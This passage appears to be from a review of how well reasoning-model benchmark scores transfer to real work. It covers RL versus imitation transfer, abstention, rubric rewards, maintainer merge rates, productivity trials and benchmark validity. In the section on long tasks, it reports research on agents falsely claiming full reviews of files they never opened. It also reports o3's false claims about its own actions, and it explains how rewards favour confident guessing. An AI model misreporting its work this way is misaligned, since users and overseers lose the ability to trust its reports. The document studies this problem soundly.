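Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured this for more than 20 open reasoning models. They used four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning and four that need little reasoning. For each group, they averaged the model's relative gains over its starting model:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before

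Their transferability index compares a group's gain with the gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the relative gain was half as large as in mathematics, and a negative index means that the model got worse.

Nine of the 15 models listed in the paper had learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions, and all nine got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The other six were trained by reinforcement learning, and five of them got better at those tasks. But all six had started from base models, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models had started from chat models, which already followed instructions well and so had more room to get worse.

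Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, and the other was trained using GRPO with a reward for the right answer.

| Benchmark | Before | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
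| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

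The GRPO copy improved on all eight benchmarks outside mathematics, while the imitation copy got worse on six of them. Huan and colleagues conclude that skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over well.

The index makes the transfer look larger than it is. The index for other reasoning, calculated from the scores in the table, is 84 for GRPO and 86 for imitation, although the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. Most of each value comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7% on multiple-choice questions, probably because it often failed to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15 for GRPO and to about zero for imitation. CoQA has a similarly large effect on the index for the last group. The safer conclusion is that GRPO on mathematics helped with science and programming and did no harm elsewhere.

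Imitation may do more damage because it trains the model to reproduce another model's text word by word, while GRPO reinforces text that the model wrote itself. Huan and colleagues asked both copies to write a resignation email and compared their word choices with the base model's. The choices shifted at 14 tokens for the GRPO copy and 158 for the imitation copy. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long calculation.

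Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, think that short training explains much of the damage. Huan and colleagues had trained the imitation copy for only one and a half passes through its data. Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on about 20,000 worked solutions and saw similarly weak transfer after one pass. Over eight passes, scores outside mathematics first dipped, while answers became very long, and then recovered. By the end, scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval. However, a model from another family still scored 4 points lower on IFEval than before training.

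Ren and colleagues also trained the model on worked solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose to 53.0%, although the game contains no science. They suggest that the model had learned procedures such as checking its work and backtracking from dead ends. If so, mathematics training mostly transfers such procedures, which would help most on problems where the model already knows the relevant facts.

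The two studies also report different starting scores for Qwen3-14B-Base. It scored 60.4% on MATH-500 and 35.7% on HaluEval in one study, and 77.8% and 54.7% in the other. A low starting score can make later gains look too large, as in the RLVR papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised.

### Fields that need their own practice

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 base models on each field's 3,000 problems and one copy on all 18,000, then tested every copy in every field.

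Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other fields, while scores in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the training included problems of the same kind. Training on other fields raised scores more on easy benchmarks such as MATH-500 than on hard ones such as AIME 2024. The copy of the model trained on a mixture of fields did about as well in each field as the copy trained only on that field, or better.

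Cheng and colleagues think that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out skills in those fields. This fits the finding that even random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics scores. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not measure how much of each field the training data contained and tested only one model family.

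Focusing on harder mathematics made the gains narrower. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME 2024 when the researchers trained it mainly on harder problems than when they used the full range (21.7% versus 15.8%), but it scored lower on HumanEval (73.1% versus 82.3%). A developer who tuned training using only AIME scores would not notice the loss in programming.

They then trained Guru, two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 92,000 problems from all six fields. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter version with Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the same base model but trained mainly on mathematics.

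| Average score | Guru-32B | Open Reasoner Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two mathematics and two science benchmarks | 53.8% | 59.8% |
| All 17 benchmarks | 54.2% | 47.5% |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) alone | 45.2% | 0.5% |

Either model can lead by about 6 points, depending on which benchmarks are averaged. Guru's lead on Zebra puzzles is unsurprising because it was trained on puzzles of the same kind. Training in six fields didn't reliably improve scores on IFEval and LiveBench, the two of the 17 benchmarks outside those fields. Guru-32B beat Open Reasoner Zero on both, but the 7-billion-parameter Guru scored lower on both than General Reasoner, a model trained mostly on science and mathematics.

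Medicine, law and finance are further from contest problems. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. On average, the trained models gained 2.9 points in the fields they were trained on and lost 3.2 points in other fields. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on questions about medicine, law, finance and general facts.

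Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own field, so the averages include some training that failed. Some scores also seem to reflect problems with answer format. For example, one starting model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark whose answers are yes, no or maybe, where random guessing would score far higher.

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 mathematics problems. The model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on other tasks. A small Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 on other tasks.

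Huan and colleagues may have found more transfer than Hu and colleagues because they started with a different kind of model. Their base model was learning to reason at length for the first time, which can help in many fields. Hu and colleagues used a distilled model that already reasoned at length, so more training on mathematics may have taught it little that was useful in law or medicine. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that gains from the first round of reinforcement learning may carry over better than gains from later rounds.

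### When the right answer is "I don't know"

Ordinary questions sometimes have no answer or leave out essential information. A model trained on contest problems, which always have an answer, gets no practice at recognizing such questions, and the usual reward discourages it from expressing uncertainty.

A model may be trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If it has a chance p of being right, it gets an average reward of p by answering and 0 by saying "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher average reward than admitting uncertainty.

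When only correct answers earn a reward, GRPO discourages a model from admitting doubt as much as from answering wrongly. Suppose that, in eight attempts at a problem, a model guesses correctly once, guesses wrongly four times and says "I don't know" three times. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other seven attempts gets −0.38.

A penalty for wrong answers can change this. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the right penalty is t/(1 − t). The average reward for answering is then

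p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward at 60% confidence | Average reward at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 3, the right guess in the GRPO example gets an advantage of +1.44, each "I don't know" gets +0.83 and each wrong guess gets −0.98. The model now learns to prefer saying "I don't know" to guessing wrong. To use the threshold well, it must also be calibrated, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. However, a model that starts out wrong on most problems could learn to decline them all before it learns to solve any.

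*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses the same incentive to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent this. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, told to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers want high scores on benchmarks that give no credit for doing so. They therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know", and think a few extra tests for hallucination would have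 little effect while the main rankings keep rewarding guesses. The same incentive may partly explain why the reasoning models that Tu and colleagues tested left so few questions unanswered.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, concern something nobody knows or depend on events after the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues also made unanswerable versions of GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and part of MMLU by deleting the information before the final question.

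"AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions" compared two reasoning models, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one called s1.1, with the chat models they were trained from. The reasoning models recognised unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and were worse at this even in mathematics and science. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more answerable problems but got no better at declining unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it got worse. Larger models were hardly better than small ones at recognising unanswerable questions.

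Both reasoning models had learned by imitation, so the 24% figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 models provide a more direct test because a version was published at each stage of training. The two stages before reinforcement learning (RLVR) mostly improved abstention, but the RLVR stage made the models less likely to abstain.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) give stronger evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 contest problems. This reduced how often the models refused unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80%. In one test problem, a number is erased from a set of consecutive whole numbers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. With that detail removed, the trained model assumed that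 there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Both 7 and 37 fit the altered problem, so it has no single correct answer.

Models often seem to detect that a question is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning than in the final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on the distinction. These findings suggest that changing which responses are rewarded in training could correct much of this behaviour.

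Shi and colleagues tried this by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable and giving a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model then refused 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. On factual questions, which were not part of the training, it refused 99% instead of 9%. A smaller mathematics model changed much less, refusing 4% of the word problems instead of 0% and 35% of the factual questions instead of 16%.

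With this change, the Qwen chat model's accuracy stayed at 72% on MATH-500 but was 5 points lower on GSM8K and 7 points lower on AMC 2023 than after ordinary training. About 13% of the edited problems that the researchers checked were not properly unanswerable, so some of the training probably taught the model to give up on problems it could solve. The 99% result is also hard to judge, because every question in that test was unanswerable and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

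The reasoning models in these two benchmark studies date from early 2025 or earlier, so their refusal rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for 2026 models. Tests and training runs still reward guessing when they score an expression of doubt the same as a wrong answer.

### Rewards from written criteria

Medical advice, legal analysis and essays seldom have a single right answer for a program to match. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and have another model judge whether the response meets each one. With weights that add up to 1, the reward can be

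r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where cᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct answer.

For the question about the dog, a rubric might give 0.6 for asking its weight, 0.3 for explaining how to calculate the dose and 0.1 for clear writing. The reply "50 mg", based on an invented weight of 10 kg, would earn 0.1. A reply that clearly explains the calculation and asks for the weight would earn 1. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, and they can also reward a model for asking for missing information.

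*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a study in which automatic checks for problems with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended questions, worked better than either kind of reward alone. Rubrics can also help in mathematics, by penalising faulty steps that happen to lead to the right number. If these methods work widely, the skills that developers can train will depend less on what a program can check, and the unevenness across tasks that Wei calls a jagged edge should shrink.

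Moving beyond mathematics and code can also mean relying again on a grader that makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues used a small model to grade science answers and considered its grades noisier than those from programs. Partly for that reason, they filtered the science questions more strictly and kept only about 3,600 of 31,700.

The mistakes do more harm when the judge used in training, or a similar one, also grades the benchmark. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are good before training, and that the judge passes all of them. It also passes 10% of the bad ones because they sound authoritative, so the model scores 46%. Training rewards whatever the judge passes, so the model gets slightly better and sounds much more authoritative. Now 45% of its answers are good, but the judge also passes 60% of the bad ones. The score rises by 32 points to 78%, although the share of good answers has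 risen by only 5 points.

New questions don't solve this, because the judge would make the same mistakes on them. A different judge helps only if its weaknesses are different, and models from the same company or trained on similar data may have the same ones. A judge's accuracy on other models' answers is also a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained model's. In AbstentionBench, the judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time, but Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on answers from two ordinary chat models, not on those of the reasoning models. Experts would need to mark a sample of the same model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which are which, and compare the gain in their marks with the gain in the judge's.

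## From solving checkable tasks to doing useful work

Companies present high scores on AIME or SWE-bench Verified as a reason to use a model at work, but the inference holds only if the work resembles the test. Benchmark tasks usually have a clear goal and explicit criteria for success, take a short time and end in something a program can check. Ordinary work often has none of these features. Somebody has to find out what the client really wants, follow unwritten standards, keep a project on course for weeks and judge whether the result is good. If models are weaker at these things than at contest problems, that would help explain Sutskever's puzzle about why high scores have come with small economic effects.

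Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, illustrates the difference with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features the agent can leave out and describes the hidden checks, which require the new code to match the original library's results and run at least 5,000 times as fast on average. A colleague would be more likely to complain that the program is slow. The developer would then have to find the slow part, decide how fast is fast enough and avoid breaking whatever depends on it.

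### What project maintainers reject

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often software maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

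Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches merged gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced a mergeable patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even after adjusting for strict reviewers, about four in ten patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR's summary gives the share as roughly half. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the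 program or failed to fix the bug.

METR also converted both measures into time horizons. Here, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
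| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough, because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. Still, the tests overstated every model's performance, by varying factors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first in both columns, while GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. Merge rates also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available when released.

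METR does not think the study shows a limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It found only one exception in a check of 27 tasks, but OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject valid solutions, so the true merge rates may be somewhat higher. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

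The patches were small, with human versions averaging about 17 changed lines. METR (2025) had made a similar comparison on 18 much larger tasks, with its own staff as reviewers. Neither study includes a model from the past year, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A patch that needs changes can still save its user time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

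S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

with an adjustment for how long the developers expected each task to take. A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the tools slowed the developers down. Beforehand they had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20%.

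The trial tested the AI tools in a difficult setting. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models, and the tools they tested are now long out of date. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

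A follow-up that began in August 2025 had 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI often declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

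When developers hold tasks back from a study, it can miss almost any benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours without AI but 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

One way round this is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this design by giving participants eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached with Opus 4.6 in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Newer models can therefore help people more than older ones do. But the task is as easy to check as a benchmark, because the result is measured by how fast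 the program runs. The pilot also doesn't compare AI with no AI.

Surveys report larger gains. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), respondents reported a median speed-up of three times and estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they had the first trial's results in mind. For March 2025, respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. Developers in the first trial worked more slowly with AI at around that time, although they were different people and the trial measured time, not value.

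### Tests modelled on paid work

Some newer benchmarks base their tasks on work people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in sectors such as finance, health care and government. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a human expert, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In an updated set of results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time.

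This grader can recognise good work that no program could check, which is a large improvement on exact matching. The score still depends on how ties are counted. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 30% scores 40% if only wins count and 70% if ties count too, and the public leaderboard reports both kinds of figure. GDPval also leaves out much of a job, because each task comes with a written description of what to produce, so the model doesn't have to work out, for example, that the client needs a spreadsheet.

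Artificial Analysis runs its own version. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks models by Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins, with a tie as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the three are practically level. The ratings alone don't show how any of them compares with a human expert.

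FrontierCode 2.0 separates models much more. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and marking criteria for projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Cognition reports a top score of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 17.7% for Kimi K3. These scores combine how many solutions pass the blocking criteria with how much credit those solutions earn, so 45.5% is not the share of solutions that would be merged. For example, a model would score about the same if 57% of its solutions passed the blocking criteria and each earned 80% of the credit.

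Some of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related piece of code, the agent should fix both. OpenAI's auditors treated unstated requirements as a flaw in SWE-bench, but Cognition includes them deliberately. The two views are compatible as long as a good developer could infer the requirements from the request and the existing code. A good developer could infer that a repeated bug should be fixed in both places, but no one could infer the name of a particular helper function. What a good developer would infer is a matter of judgement, though, and Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that coding is far from solved.

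In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of results across many benchmarks. Epoch is one research organisation, and other employers might accept less. Still, comparing this result with GDPval shows that a model can often produce a better document than an expert and yet fall short of what an employer would want from a member of staff.

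### Long tasks and the agent's own report

Each task in these tests stands alone, but people's work often builds on their earlier work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests drawn from 140 open-source projects, with each request building on the last. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests when given them separately, but only 51% when the requests were chained.

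Gupta traces the difference to mistakes that the agents missed. An agent declares a request finished when its own tests pass. If those tests miss an error, the next request fails about twice as often. Agents were also poor at finding such errors by reading the code: they judged correctly whether an implementation worked only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Telling an agent once that its work was wrong and letting it try a repair raised completion in chains from 51% to 59%. A benchmark that starts every task from correct code doesn't reveal this weakness, which would most affect users who have no reliable way to check the work.

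Users often have only an agent's own summary to tell them what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to test whether those summaries are true. They gave twelve models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set of files was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers then searched the log of each run and counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared.

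Agents left at least one assigned file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what five of the models reported about the unopened files.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
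| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

(The last three columns are shares of the runs with unopened files.)

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that skipped files missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users at least knew to look further. When the researchers told agents to share the work among several copies, more runs covered every file, but most of the incomplete reviews still misled the user.

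Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because a grader who sees only the final answer can't tell a thorough review from a confident summary. They did not test this. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for o3's false claims about its own actions, and had responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete runs.

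The OverclaimBench percentages apply to demanding jobs. The researchers designed the scenarios to make thorough work difficult, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. Serious cases appear to be much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted, since Zhang looked for severe cases in all kinds of session and OverclaimBench counted any undisclosed gap. Milder cases also take up users' time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) studied real sessions in which the agent later admitted a false report,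 and found that sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes.

### How benchmark makers support their claims

Benchmark developers could warn readers about such gaps, but the November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues shows that they seldom have the evidence to do so. The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, the researchers recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and how its developers justified their conclusions.

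About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations. At least some of the questions in 27% of the benchmarks were chosen because they were easy to get. Only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and readers would need that comparison before treating a score as a sign of usefulness.

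Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for anyone building a benchmark.

1. Define the ability, including what the test leaves out.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of interest.
4. When reusing old questions, explain their limitations.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
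6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail for the expected reasons.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the ability and matters in practice.

They apply the list to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its makers also presented it as a probe of informal reasoning. This broader claim needs more support, because solving a word problem takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. Inferring that a model is "good at reasoning" from its AIME score, or "good at software engineering" from its SWE-bench Verified score, is a similar leap.

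The review covers only papers from academic conferences, so it misses many of the benchmarks that companies build and promote. It can show that a benchmark's makers did not present evidence that it is valid, but not that the benchmark is invalid. Other people may find evidence of validity later, for instance by comparing the benchmark's results with those of different tests.

### Why the scores still carried information

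Psychologists judge a test partly by comparing its results with those of other tests. The results should agree with tests that measure the same quality (convergent validity) and agree less with tests that measure different qualities (discriminant validity).

Language-model benchmarks do well on the first requirement. In Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's comparison of 61 models, a single factor accounted for most of the variation in scores even before the models had any extra training. Recent tests that resemble real work also agree to some extent. Claude Opus 5.5 comes first on both FrontierCode 2.0 and GDPval-AA, although one consists of software changes and the other mostly of office documents, and different people built and graded them. If leaks or practice for particular tests explained most of the scores, there would be little reason to expect a model that did well on one test to do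 well on the other.

The same comparison of 61 models gives less support for specific claims. Before the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed barely more than the average pair of benchmarks, so a high mathematics score was more a sign of general strength than of particular strength in mathematics. Benchmarks can also agree across older and newer models without measuring a common ability, if developers train each new model for all the popular tests at once. Comparing models released at about the same time, as on FrontierCode and GDPval-AA, partly avoids this problem.

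Progress on Humanity's Last Exam is too large to dismiss. The paper that introduced the benchmark in early 2025 reported a best score of 8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer score is with tools, and more computation also helps, though AISI's much larger budgets added only about 12 points on this benchmark. Leaked questions may also have raised the score. All three effects would have to be very large to produce a 66-point rise without much better models. The exam's questions still have answers that a grader can check, so the rise is better evidence of progress in knowledge and problem-solving than in the rest of a specialist's job.

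Open problems in mathematics make an even better test of ability, because there is no answer to leak and a convincing tone won't get a wrong proof past checking. AI has now proved major open theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. These results show that reasoning models are good at more than school contests, and unlike a high AIME score, a new theorem has value in itself. As a measurement, though, a famous proof resembles a best-of-n score, because it shows what a system achieved on one problem with a great deal of effort, not how often similar attempts fail.

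In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies' race to solve them harms mathematics.

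Some people who don't doubt the models' skill question the construct validity of using solved problems to measure progress in mathematics. When people wrote all the proofs, whoever solved a problem usually understood why the theorem was true and could teach the method to others, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of the field's progress. A machine can prove a theorem before anyone understands why it is true. Some mathematicians may gain that understanding later by studying the proof, but the count doesn't measure whether they have.

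### From faster coding to more output

If high scores lead to useful work, the effect should eventually appear in what companies produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to the amount of software the firms produced.

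With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, included more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. This is consistent with agents writing code that passes tests but doesn't satisfy the people responsible for it, as in METR's study of maintainers. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code, 30 on review and 30 on everything else. If AI halves the writing time but makes review 20% longer, the total falls to 20 + 36 + 30 = 86 hours, which raises output by about 16%.

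Some evidence suggests much larger gains in some places. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's merged changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Maintainers had accepted those changes, so the evidence doesn't depend on a benchmark's tests. However, the time estimates came from three AI models, and the contributors are probably among the most skilled users of such tools.

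Research at AI companies may be another case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, after an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The argument is partly circular, since it measures AI's usefulness in research by how fast benchmark scores rise. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) considered verifiable tasks and research separately. It rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought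 it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research.

AI's effect on the economy as a whole is still disputed. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". Slow adoption could explain this just as well as weak models could. If a fifth of workers use AI and each produces 10% more, total output rises by only 2%, no matter how much the models could help the other four fifths. Firms may also need years to reorganise review, training and management around the new tools.

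Unlike national statistics, experiments in which people definitely use the tools can separate the two explanations. Slow adoption is no longer a good explanation for experienced programmers, since so many of them refused to work without AI that METR considers the results of its follow-up trial unreliable. How much they gain is still unknown, and their refusal makes it harder to measure.
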